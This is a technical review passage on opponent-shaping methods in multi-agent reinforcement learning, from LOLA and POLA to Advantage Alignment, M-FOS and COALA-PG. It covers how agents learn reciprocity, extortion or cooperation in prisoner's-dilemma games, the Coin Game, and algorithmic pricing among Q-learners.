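Willi and colleagues proved that two agents with correct beliefs about each other can still overreach. In the Tandem game, some consistent update rules fail to preserve any of the stable resting points. The result disproved a common suspicion that LOLA leaves good resting points because of its false assumption.

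On the prisoner's dilemma, every algorithm Willi and colleagues tried learned to defect when the look-ahead rate was as low as 0.03. At a rate of 1, COLA found a policy that resembled a noisier tit-for-tat, with a total payoff close to the best possible. They describe this result inconsistently, since their introduction denies that COLA finds tit-for-tat. The networks also did not quite solve the equations in this game. The remaining error was about 1, far below the 381 of a LOLA agent with four levels of anticipation, but high compared with COLA's error in simpler games.

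Two of their other games bear on commitment. In an ultimatum game, the proposer can split $10 evenly or keep $8. Only COLA consistently reached the even split at a high look-ahead rate, and every method ended with the unfair split at low rates. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Stable Opponent Shaping and the Taylor-expansion version of LOLA both crashed, while COLA swerved, as did LOLA when it differentiated the exact return after the opponent's step. Whether LOLA agents swerved in this game therefore depended only on whether they used the approximation.

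### The same policy in different parameters

Another weakness of LOLA is that its updates depend on how a policy is parameterised. It takes steps in parameter space, where many settings can produce the same behaviour. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gave two neural networks different weights that encoded the same policy. After one LOLA update, the networks played quite differently.

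How the policy is parameterized also determines whether agents learn to reciprocate at all. With one adjustable number for each of the five probabilities, LOLA found tit-for-tat every time, given some tuning. When a neural network produced the probabilities instead, LOLA failed to find it whenever the gains from cooperation were modest. Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping the five numbers but mixing them together before converting them to probabilities. This left the set of possible policies unchanged, but LOLA never found tit-for-tat.

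Their alternative, POLA, measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes. Ben looks for the policy that maximises

his return after Ann's update − β × (distance between his new and old policies),

and assumes that Ann makes her update in the same way. Zhao and colleagues prove that if each of these problems has a single solution, two parameter settings that encode the same policy always lead to the same new policy. This holds for an ideal version, which is usually too expensive to compute. The practical versions take many small steps towards its solution.

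In 20 runs per setting, the approximation found tit-for-tat with either representation and kept most of its success when the parameters were mixed. Zhao and colleagues counted a pair as having found tit-for-tat if it earned over 80% of the best joint payoff and both agents cooperated with probability below 0.65 after a defection. They call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and the second is lenient. In one of their main settings, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.335 and raises its opponent's by 0.665, so a learner gains from cooperating only if its opponent's degree of reciprocity exceeds about 1/2. An agent that always returns cooperation and forgives 64% of defections would pass the test, but its degree of reciprocity is only 0.36, so its opponent would do better to defect.

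The harder experiments are more persuasive. Zhao and colleagues trained ten pairs of recurrent networks that could condition on the whole history of play. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other but defected with high probability against a program that always defects. LOLA pairs often ended in mutual defection. In the Coin Game, POLA agents earned close to the cooperative maximum of 1/3 per step with each other, and close to zero, the best possible score, against an opponent that always defects. LOLA agents quickly learned to grab every coin. This differs from the original experiment, but differences in set-up rule out a direct comparison.

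### Looking further ahead

LOLA forecasts an opponent's learning only crudely, by looking one step ahead, but a longer forecast destroyed cooperation in an experiment by Meulemans and colleagues. Using exact returns and 64 random seeds, they trained pairs of agents with a later version of LOLA that simulates several naive steps by the opponent. The pairs cooperated when the algorithm simulated few steps but earned little when it simulated 20.

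Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy from the end of a 20-step run and trained a fresh naive learner against it. The learner came to cooperate on unfair terms. Both agents in the original run had therefore learned to extort, and were playing their extortion strategies against each other rather than simply defecting.

The simplified game described earlier shows why a long forecast leads to extortion. If Ben's degree of reciprocity is even slightly above 1/2, a naive Ann eventually cooperates in every round, and the more steps Ben simulates, the more likely his forecast is to reach that point. His best policy is therefore never to cooperate after a defection and to return her cooperation only slightly more than half the time. This would earn him almost 1.5 per round and leave her almost nothing. But if Ann has learned the same policy, both end up with 0, as two extortioners do.

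Meulemans and colleagues argue that a short forecast works because the simulated naive learner starts with the real opponent's parameters and has not moved far from them after a few steps. Ben is then still learning largely against Ann's actual policy. If she is an extortioner, he does better to cooperate with her, just as a naive learner would, and the same goes for her. After 20 steps the simulated learner no longer resembles her, and only the incentive to shape her learning remains. Adding the ordinary naive gradient back into the 20-step update improved the agents' returns, which supports this account.

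LOLA's success therefore depends on looking ahead by the right amount. If η is too small, the agent is practically naive and defects, while if it forecasts too far ahead, it demands terms that a second agent of the same kind will not accept. Tit-for-tat emerges from a compromise between influencing the opponent and adapting to it, though LOLA was not designed to strike that compromise.

### Shaping through the opponent's values

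All these methods simulate a change in the opponent's parameters and differentiate through it, which takes a lot of computation when the networks are large. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, replaced the simulated update with an assumption about how the opponent, Ann, chooses actions. Let Q₂(s, b) be Ann's expected return if she takes action b in situation s. LOQA assumes that she takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q₂(s, b)), so she is more likely to take actions with higher expected returns.

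Ben's later behaviour affects these values. If he retaliates, her expected return from defecting falls, and under the assumption, the probability that she defects falls too. LOQA adds this effect to Ben's policy gradient. He can estimate the effect from games already played, without computing second derivatives.

On the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, LOQA reached a policy similar to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Aghajohari and colleagues observed that the agents eventually did nothing but cooperate with each other, and that further training on such games made them less likely to retaliate. The training data no longer included the states that call for retaliation. Naive learners lose reciprocity in much the same way, but the LOQA update contains a term meant to sustain it.

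In the Coin Game, Aghajohari and colleagues trained each LOQA agent against copies of itself, including versions drawn from a store of up to 10,000 earlier ones. Over ten seeds, the results were close to POLA's and took a quarter of the computing time. LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.30 per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation, and −0.05 against an agent that always defects. Without the copies or the store of earlier versions, they cooperated less with each other and lost more to defectors.

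The performance gap between the methods grew on larger grids, where an agent must make several moves to retaliate after an opponent steals its coin. Random exploration rarely finds such a sequence. Aghajohari and colleagues set a standard that required both cooperation in self-play and resistance to defection. All three LOQA runs met it on grids up to 6 by 6, and two did at 7 by 7. No POLA run met it on any grid larger than 3 by 3. The POLA runs used settings its developers had chosen for the small grid, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

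### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to one extra term. The *advantage* of a move is the difference between the return that follows it and the return the player could expect in that situation on average. Ordinary policy gradient methods make moves with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces Ben's advantage at time t, A₁(t), with

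A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ over k < t of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where A₂(t) is Ann's advantage and β sets the weight of the shaping term. The sum in brackets records whether the game so far has gone better or worse for Ben than he expected. Taken alone, the extra term works as follows:

| | Move helps the opponent | Move hurts the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Game has gone well for the agent | More likely | Less likely |
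| Game has gone badly for the agent | Less likely | More likely |

Duque and colleagues derived this term, which looks like reciprocity, from Ben's own return rather than adding it by hand. The derivation assumes that Ann is trying to maximise her own return and chooses actions in the way LOQA supposes, and it involves some simplification. They also prove that LOQA's shaping term is the same except for a scaling factor, and that LOLA also multiplies one player's advantages by the other's under a restrictive condition on the opponent's parameters.

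Unlike LOLA, Advantage Alignment never moves agents away from a Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium, all the moves a player actually makes are equally good, so their advantages are zero and the extra term vanishes. Because mutual defection is also an equilibrium, the method succeeds only if it steers agents away from defection before they settle on it.

Recurrent networks that could see the whole history of a 16-round prisoner's dilemma learned something close to tit-for-tat in ten runs. In the Coin Game, the agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and permanent defectors could not exploit them.

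Duque and colleagues also built a bargaining game in which two agents bid for items that they value differently. Both do well if each bids high only for what it values most. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, bid high for everything. A second group of PPO agents, trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, cooperated with each other but also kept cooperating when an ordinary PPO agent took advantage of them. Advantage Alignment agents bid high at the start of an episode and moved towards cooperation as it went on. They also competed successfully against an agent that always bid high.

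The largest test was Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which seven agents see only part of the map, as raw pixels. They eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters. Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an exploiter baseline, while the best competing method reached 0.94. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of a contest and reported the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The trained agents kept more bushes alive for longer, but a score based on apples eaten does not distinguish punishing overharvesting from showing restraint.

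Because the method scales well, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adopts it for training language models.

### An investment game

In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, investors decide which companies to fund, and climate disasters destroy capital. With more than two players, each agent multiplies its own past advantages by the sum of the other agents' current advantages.

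The original simulation posed only a weak social dilemma. Even when investors cared almost only about companies' environmental scores, total wealth and spending on mitigation hardly changed. Duque and colleagues therefore made mitigation 70 times as effective, which created a conflict between private and collective interests.

In this version, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than any group of PPO agents, including those with strong environmental incentives. They spent less on mitigation but reduced climate risk to the same level, the lowest the simulation allows. Wealth was also more evenly distributed among the companies. PPO agents that maximised the sum of all rewards did well only with up to two companies and two investors. The comparison is not exact because all Advantage Alignment companies shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another, whereas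 the PPO agents trained separately, since sharing made their results worse.

Duque and colleagues offer an explanation that makes it less clear how much of the cooperation comes from reciprocity. Each agent estimates its future reward, and these estimates lag behind while its policy is improving. The agent therefore keeps doing better than it expected, and the sum of past advantages is positive on average. A positive sum makes the agent favour moves that help the others, whatever they have done. If the sum is large enough, the agent in effect maximises everyone's total reward. This bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may have kept the agents from settling into mutual defection. If so, part of the method's success comes from a temporary estimation error. Results for total wealth and climate risk cannot separate that effect from reciprocity.

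### What the agent must know about its opponent

These methods differ greatly in how much they require an agent to know:

| Method | Knowledge of the opponent |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Its payoffs and policy parameters, or a model of its policy fitted to observed moves |
| Stable Opponent Shaping | Its payoffs, parameters and gradients |
| COLA | Its payoffs, parameters and gradients |
| POLA | Its payoffs and policy, which the agent can infer from moves, and a simulator of the game |
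| LOQA | Its rewards and action values, which the agent can estimate |
| Advantage Alignment | Its rewards, from which the agent estimates its advantages |

This kind of access is easy to arrange when one research team trains both agents, but much harder when the agents have different owners. Some later work still requires it. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), for example, assumes that an agent can see its opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients. Fitted models are a partial substitute, since POLA loses little by using them but LOLA loses much of its cooperation in the Coin Game.

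Even the less demanding methods require access to the opponent's rewards. In the bargaining game, Duque and colleagues made the value of every item public, since Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over PPO. An opponent that could gain by misrepresenting its preferences would not reveal them so readily. Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG, which needs none of this information because its agent watches the opponent learn over many games.

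## Experiments with agents trained across an opponent's whole course of learning

LOLA and the methods derived from it calculate how an opponent will learn. An agent can also learn this from experience, through the meta-game described in the first section. It plays a naive opponent from the opponent's first game to its last, adds up its own rewards, adjusts its policy and starts again with a fresh opponent. Ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to train the agent because the opponent's learning rule stays the same from one run to the next. The agent doesn't have to know the opponent's payoffs or differentiate through the opponent's updates, and it can take a hundred updates into account instead of one or two.

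### M-FOS and Shaper

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method of this kind, M-FOS, in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. For the prisoner's dilemma, they used a neural network that takes both players' memory-one strategies from the last game and outputs the agent's strategy for the next one. Each training episode spans 100 updates by the opponent. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified the design in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one game to the next and clears it only when a new opponent arrives. They trained it with evolution strategies, which try many random variations of the parameters and move towards those that earned the most reward over a whole run.

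The scores below are averages per round against a naive learner. Mutual cooperation gives −1 on this scale and mutual defection −2.

| Agent | Agent's score | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 |

The first three rows come from Lu and colleagues, who calculated returns exactly. Khan and colleagues sampled games of finite length, and in their set-up M-FOS scored −0.6 and the naive learner −2.3.

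No fixed policy can earn more than −0.5 against an opponent that best responds, but Shaper earned more than that against a naive learner. Shaper and M-FOS both pushed the learner below −2, a payoff it could always have secured by defecting. M-FOS did so by playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternating between an extortion-like policy and defection. The learner changed its policy in steps too small to adapt to these switches. In the theory section, Ben exploited the same weakness by changing his action after round 500.

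Lu and colleagues then removed the weakness by showing the opponent M-FOS's next policy in advance and giving it a thousand gradient steps to find a good response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the payoffs available to its opponent lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they do under an extortion strategy.

When two M-FOS agents trained together, they cooperated, scoring −1.01 with strategies close to tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) points out that M-FOS has two training procedures, one against naive learners and one in self-play, so these were not the agents that had exploited naive learners. The self-play procedure starts with only naive opponents and gradually replaces them all with other M-FOS agents. Lu and colleagues adopted this schedule because self-play from scratch was unstable and depended heavily on the starting policies.

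When M-FOS played Chicken against LOLA, the result depended on which agent committed first. In this version, a crash gave each driver a payoff of −100. After a single update, LOLA usually went straight, and two LOLA agents crashed so often that they averaged −85.96. M-FOS started from a random policy, learned to swerve and averaged −0.94, while LOLA averaged 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its policy for the first game, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

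M-FOS exploits its opponents only because it maximises its own reward. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an M-FOS agent that maximised the average reward of both players led every opponent tested to full cooperation. The method can also require a lot of experience. Fung and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Sample Complexity of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, derived an exponential bound on how much a variant of M-FOS needs.

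Shaper's main test was a gridworld version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and then meet to play according to what they hold. Two naive learners earned 5.56 per episode each. When Shaper played with a naive learner, Shaper earned 22.44 and its partner earned 21.49. Reciprocity contributed little to these scores. Early in each run, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, so its partner was left with "cooperate" coins and learned to play accordingly. An agent can evidently shape a learner by limiting what the learner can do, and high scores for both players don't show that either reciprocates.

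### Which action gets the credit

COALA-PG, the method of Meulemans and colleagues, keeps Shaper's single network but trains it with a policy gradient, which requires solving a credit assignment problem. Because the result of a single game is noisy, a reinforcement learner usually plays a batch of games and averages over them before updating.

Suppose Ann and Ben play 16 series of games side by side, and after each game Ann makes one update based on all 16. In one series Ben retaliates, which lowers his reward by 1. His retaliation is a small part of what Ann learns from, so her policy shifts only slightly, and he later earns just 0.1 more per series. But her new policy applies in all 16 series, so he gains 1.6 in total, and retaliating was worth it. If he looks only at the series in which he retaliated, he finds a loss of 1 and a gain of 0.1, and he learns to stop retaliating.

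A policy gradient multiplies the direction that makes an action more likely by a weight, and adds up the results for all actions. With B parallel series, COALA-PG gives each action the weight

(1/B) × (rewards in the rest of the current game) + (1/B) × (rewards in all later games, summed over all B series).

For Ben's retaliation, this comes to −1/16 + 1.6/16, which is positive. The method then sums over the series instead of averaging, because averaging would make the learning signal vanish as the batch grew. Meulemans and colleagues proved that this is the exact gradient of the agent's expected reward over the opponent's whole course of learning.

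The sampled version of M-FOS leaves out the first 1/B. It therefore compares the full loss of 1 with an average later gain of 0.1, which undervalues shaping by a factor of 16. A simpler baseline, which credits each action only with later rewards from its own series, has the same flaw. When Meulemans and colleagues measured the two parts of the gradient during training, later games contributed a substantial share of it under COALA-PG and very little under the other two rules.

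### Two extortioners learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues first studied memory-one strategies using exact gradients, without batches. Their learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. Across 64 runs, the learned policies fitted Press and Dyson's family of extortion strategies well, whereas random policies did not. An exact match would not be expected, because the agents also earned rewards while the naive learner was still adapting.

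Next, Meulemans and colleagues trained two of these extortioners against each other. Two committed extortioners earn no more than two defectors, but a small change towards cooperation can benefit a player facing an extortioner, while it only hurts one facing a defector. For example, the extortion strategy from the first section returns cooperation with probability 0.8 and never cooperates after a defection. Two players who use it end up defecting and earn 0. If Ben now cooperates once, he loses 1, but Ann returns his cooperation with probability 0.8, which is worth 1.6 to him on average and leaves him 0.6 ahead. He may then return her cooperation, she may return his, and so on, for an expected total gain of 0.6/(1 − 0.64), or about 1.67. Against a permanent defector, he would have lost 1.

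Ben's gradient therefore points towards cooperation, and so does Ann's. In the experiment, the two extortion policies turned into cooperative ones.

This means the agents are learning-aware only towards naive opponents. A memory-one agent keeps the same policy throughout a series of games and changes it only afterwards. When two such agents meet, neither observes the other learning, and each follows the ordinary naive gradient. They behave like two naive learners that start with a high degree of reciprocity, acquired by training against other opponents.

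It also explains why a group of only learning-aware agents, trained from scratch, ended in mutual defection. No agent in the group ever saw an opponent learn, so none discovered that returning cooperation can teach an opponent to cooperate. When the group also contained naive learners, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other. Training against naive learners moved them from defection towards extortion, and training against each other moved them from extortion towards cooperation.

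Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed group. An agent that always defects can do better by sometimes cooperating after a round in which only its opponent cooperated, because this rewards a naive learner's first attempts at cooperation. In eight runs that started with cooperation probabilities of 1%, the agents quickly learned to shape naive learners. They took longer to learn to cooperate in the first round, because shaping gave them no reason to. Once they did, they cooperated fully with each other.

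Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium there either. Agents that started from it moved to a policy that more quickly taught naive learners to cooperate, and still cooperated fully with each other. The policy an agent learns therefore depends on all the opponents it meets in training, including those with whom it never reaches lasting cooperation.

### Neural networks, and why M-FOS failed with them

Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment with recurrent networks that received every earlier move in a series of 20 ten-round games. The naive learners had the same kind of network but received only the moves of the current game. Against naive learners alone, COALA-PG agents earned far more than agents trained by the other rules. They defected little at first and more towards the end of the series, when less learning was left to influence.

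In the mixed group, three quarters of each agent's opponents were naive learners. The agents had to infer from play which kind of opponent they were facing. Agents trained with COALA-PG extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. The same network in the same group learned to defect when trained with either the M-FOS rule or the simpler baseline. Removing the naive learners also led COALA-PG agents to defect.

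M-FOS had reached tit-for-tat in self-play two years earlier, but Lu and colleagues used exact returns in that experiment, so credit could not be misassigned across a batch of sampled games. Their network also received both players' strategies as input. The later networks had to learn from noisy games, where the M-FOS rule gave far too much weight to the immediate loss of reward from shaping. Memory-one strategies thus succeeded because their returns could be calculated exactly, which avoided this fault, and not because they were better suited to cooperation.

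Shaper is also a sequence model, and it shaped naive learners successfully, so sequence models as such are not at fault. Evolution strategies compare total rewards over whole runs, so they don't have to divide credit among single actions. An earlier result in the Coin Game seems to count against this explanation, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a sampled policy gradient and it earned 44.26 against a PPO learner's −24.62. But Khan and colleagues found that an experienced agent can win this game by reaching every coin first, which keeps a beginner from learning anything. Their own run of M-FOS with a policy gradient earned only 0.94 in the game.

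M-FOS agents also cooperated when they trained with a COALA-PG agent. In a group that included naive learners, a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent earned average rewards of 0.850 and 0.853 per round with each other, where full cooperation would give 1. Two agents may therefore cooperate even if only one of them has learned to shape the other's learning.

### A shared river

CleanUp-lite, a two-player game that Meulemans and colleagues adapted from the Melting Pot suite, requires longer sequences of actions. Players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick in an orchard. Dirt keeps appearing in a nearby river, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up and stop growing when there are three patches. Cleaning takes time and earns nothing, so each player would rather leave it to the other. A player can also "zap" a nearby opponent, which freezes it for five steps.

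COALA-PG agents earned more against naive learners than agents trained by the other methods did. As in the prisoner's dilemma, they led the learners to cooperate on unequal terms. The learners learned to zap less, and they did more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agents did. They still earned more than they did against the other methods' agents, because the river was cleaner and there were more apples.

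Averaged over five runs, COALA-PG agents in the mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly with each other, zapped less and earned more than agents trained by the other rules. The agents cooperated, but these results don't show how they sustained it. They may have zapped less because they had given up punishing each other, or because they were still ready to punish but seldom had cause. To find out which, an experimenter would have to make one agent stop cleaning and watch how the other responds.

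Meulemans and colleagues started each naive learner in this mixed group as a copy of one of the current learning-aware agents, because it would have learned too slowly from scratch. LOLA similarly starts its simulated learner from the real opponent.

### Opponents that learn within a single game

All these experiments need naive learners that update between games while the learning-aware agents' parameters stay fixed. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether agents could do without this arrangement. Through *in-context learning*, a recurrent network can adapt to an opponent during a game by responding to what has happened so far, without changing its parameters. If this makes an agent as open to influence as a naive learner, one agent can play both roles, adapting quickly within each game and learning, through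 slower changes to its parameters, how to influence others that adapt.

Weis and colleagues trained such networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as before. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one strategy whose five cooperation probabilities were drawn at random. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. One set of agents used A2C, a standard policy gradient method that treats other agents as part of the environment.

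Another set used a new method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. Before each move it simulates 15 further rounds with this network and estimates the return Q from each action. It then chooses actions with probability proportional to

(predicted probability of the action) × exp(βQ),

where β controls how strongly the estimates count. The agent plays many games in this way, retrains the network on all the data so far and repeats the cycle 30 times. It starts from a network trained on 200,000 games between random memory-one strategies.

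Both kinds of agents came to cooperate with other learning agents in results averaged over ten random seeds. Neither method contains a term for the opponent's learning.

To find out how this happened, Weis and colleagues built up the process in steps. They first trained PPI agents only against random memory-one strategies. Most of these strategies reciprocate too little to make cooperation worthwhile, but some reciprocate enough, so an agent has to work out which kind it is facing. The trained agents did this within a few rounds and settled on a best response.

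Weis and colleagues then froze one of these agents and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. The frozen agent's parameters never changed, but its behaviour still adapted during each game, and it came to cooperate on unfair terms. The new PPI agent earned about 0.9 per round, more than the frozen agent but slightly less than the 1 that each would have earned from full cooperation. An A2C agent in the corresponding experiment earned about 1.25. It behaved irregularly, which may mean that it had found weaknesses specific to the frozen network instead of a general way to extort.

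Finally, two extortioners trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and their parameter updates then reinforced the change, so cooperation also rose over training. This worked reliably with PPI. With A2C, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into defection.

Weis and colleagues ran two ablations, each removing one element of the mixed training, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents played only against another learning agent. In the other, they faced the usual mixture of opponents but were given the opponent's identity at the start of each game, as either the exact probabilities of a memory-one strategy or a marker for a learning agent.

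### Does openness to extortion explain the cooperation?

Weis and colleagues conclude that agents cooperate because each can be extorted. An agent that adapts to its opponent is vulnerable to extortion, and when both agents adapt and try to extort each other, they end up on equal terms.

The ablation that reveals opponents' identities is the stronger evidence for this. The agents still meet the same opponents equally often, so variety alone cannot produce cooperation. But an agent no longer has to work out its opponent's strategy from play. It can use one policy against memory-one strategies and another against learners, and if it always defects against learners, no learner can influence it. The other ablation is less clear-cut for PPI, because Weis and colleagues also had the network first train on random sequences of moves instead of games. For A2C they changed only the opponents, and the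 agents still defected.

But both ablations also fit a simpler account. An agent that cannot tell learners from memory-one strategies will cooperate with a learner that acts like a reciprocating strategy, so every learner has reason to act like one. Demanding the larger share is one way to do so, but an agent could reach cooperation without ever making an unequal demand. Revealing identities or removing the memory-one strategies would also remove the incentive to act like a reciprocating strategy.

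The behaviour of partly trained agents favours the extortion account. Early in mixed training, both PPI and A2C agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later in the same game. The step-by-step experiment also showed that each stage can lead to the next, although Weis and colleagues set up the starting point of each stage. A more decisive test would be to train agents that adapt within a game but cannot learn to extort, and check whether they still cooperate.

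Weis and colleagues blame unstable training for the A2C runs that fell back into defection, but naive learning would also be expected to cause such failures, because it erodes reciprocity. Two agents that cooperate in every game get no further practice in responding to defection. In the mixed group, where A2C agents did settle on cooperation, random strategies kept supplying that practice. Varied opponents may therefore be needed to maintain reciprocity as well as to produce it. The M-FOS agents of Lu and colleagues were still cooperating when their training ended, after the last naive learners had gone, but this doesn't show how long they would have continued.

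How much variety is needed, and of what kind, is still largely unknown. Meulemans and colleagues made three quarters of their neural networks' opponents naive, and Weis and colleagues made half of their agents' opponents memory-one strategies. The balance matters in related experiments. When Meulemans and colleagues combined LOLA's shaping gradient with the naive one, they gave shaping a weight of 0.75 for forecasts of three steps but 0.4 for forecasts of 20. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) placed Shapers and naive learners together in games with three to five players. In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers. Welfare fell when Shapers were in the majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.

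The kind of opponent must matter as well. If the fixed strategies were all permanent defectors and unconditional cooperators, defection would be the best response to both, so an agent would have no reason to look for reciprocity in its opponent, and nobody could gain by offering it. Drawing the five probabilities at random happens to produce enough reciprocators to make looking worthwhile, but such a mixture is not guaranteed outside the laboratory. More sophisticated learners might also replace naive ones that do badly, whereas these experiments supply new naive learners for every run.

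The fixed length of the games is another limitation, since perfectly rational players would not cooperate if they knew which round was the last. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A larger network might learn to count the rounds, and cooperation could then break down, starting from the last round.

Weis and colleagues also analysed the fixed points of PPI training, where further training no longer changes the agents. Such points exist under fairly general assumptions, but they may not be cooperative. If an agent perfectly predicts everything that actually happens, its policy can count as a best response to its own model of the game, but that model may still be wrong about moves the agent never makes. Two PPI agents could therefore keep cooperating because each predicts that the other would retaliate, even if neither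 would.

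## Experiments with ordinary reinforcement learners and with reciprocity in the reward

Weis and colleagues' A2C agents learned to reciprocate without any model of how their opponents learn, but they needed a mixture of opponents that the experimenters chose. Some economists have reported retaliation by simpler agents that set prices and train only against each other. Others reply that these agents only seem to retaliate, because they never finished learning.

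### Price competition between Q-learners

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, the firms simultaneously choose from 15 prices. A firm that undercuts its rival wins some of the rival's customers. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both firms charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. The game is thus a prisoner's dilemma with more than two actions.

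A Q-learner sets each firm's price. It sees only the two prices of the last period, so it distinguishes 15 × 15 = 225 states, and it keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of what each price a is worth in each state s. After it charges a price and earns a profit π, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the new state, α is the learning rate and δ, here 0.95, is the discount factor. The agent usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks one at random, but less and less often as training goes on. The rival's last price is simply part of the state, and the update ignores the fact that the rival is learning too.

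Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. On average, the agents earned 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over the competitive level. When the agents could not remember past prices, and so could not punish, their extra profit was little more than the coarse price grid produces by itself.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to undercut its rival for one period and then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in response, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutting agent's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%. No agent learned grim trigger, presumably because a single random price during training would have set off a permanent price war.

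This directly tests what the learners do off the usual path of play, and it seems to show that naive learners can discover punishment by themselves. In about half of the sessions, the two strategies were also best responses to each other in the states that play reached. They were very rarely best responses in all 225 states, so, like tit-for-tat, they were generally not subgame perfect. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also reports punishment by Q-learners in a simpler market, where the most successful ones learned win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov.

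### Punishment or incomplete learning?

High prices alone are weak evidence that agents have learned to collude. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), PPO agents reach profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, but they charge high prices whatever the rival does. Such agents have not discovered that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call such outcomes "spurious", as opposed to genuine collusion, which the agents learn to sustain by strategy.

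The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes argued that high prices can result from the way an algorithm learns. In their simulations, short-sighted agents priced competitively once they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, replied that the two sets of algorithms explore differently, and that agents that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

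That reply leaves open whether the price war after a forced cut is a punishment. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars also follow when one agent raises its price, which can only help its rival. Some pairs settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from those. Punishing every departure can still be part of an equilibrium, as Epivent and Lambin acknowledge, but it is an odd rule to learn for deterring undercutting.

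In the most thorough test so far, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market. They reproduced the original result. When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival nearly always lowered its own price in response, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then froze each agent in turn and calculated the most profitable plan against it, which is possible because a market with a frozen rival is an ordinary decision problem, here with 225 states. On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the strategy the other agent had learned. Both agents were already playing a best response in only one pair.

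Undercutting can look unprofitable in the forced-cut test even when a better plan exists, because the cheater goes back to its learned strategy after one period. That strategy has had little practice in price wars, so the measured loss comes partly from the rival's punishment and partly from the cheater's own poor reaction to it. A cheater that planned its next few prices around the rival's response would do better. Checking one departure at a time proves that a policy is optimal only if the policy passes in every state, including those that play never reaches. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this explains why the original study found so many equilibria. Their own shorter training also explains some of the difference between the two studies, since the best plan gained only 10.4% against five pairs that they trained until the strategies were stable.

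They also matched frozen agents with agents from other training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop, but their agents kept learning and recovered much of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time. Q-learners in this market therefore do not learn a form of reciprocity that they can use with a new opponent.

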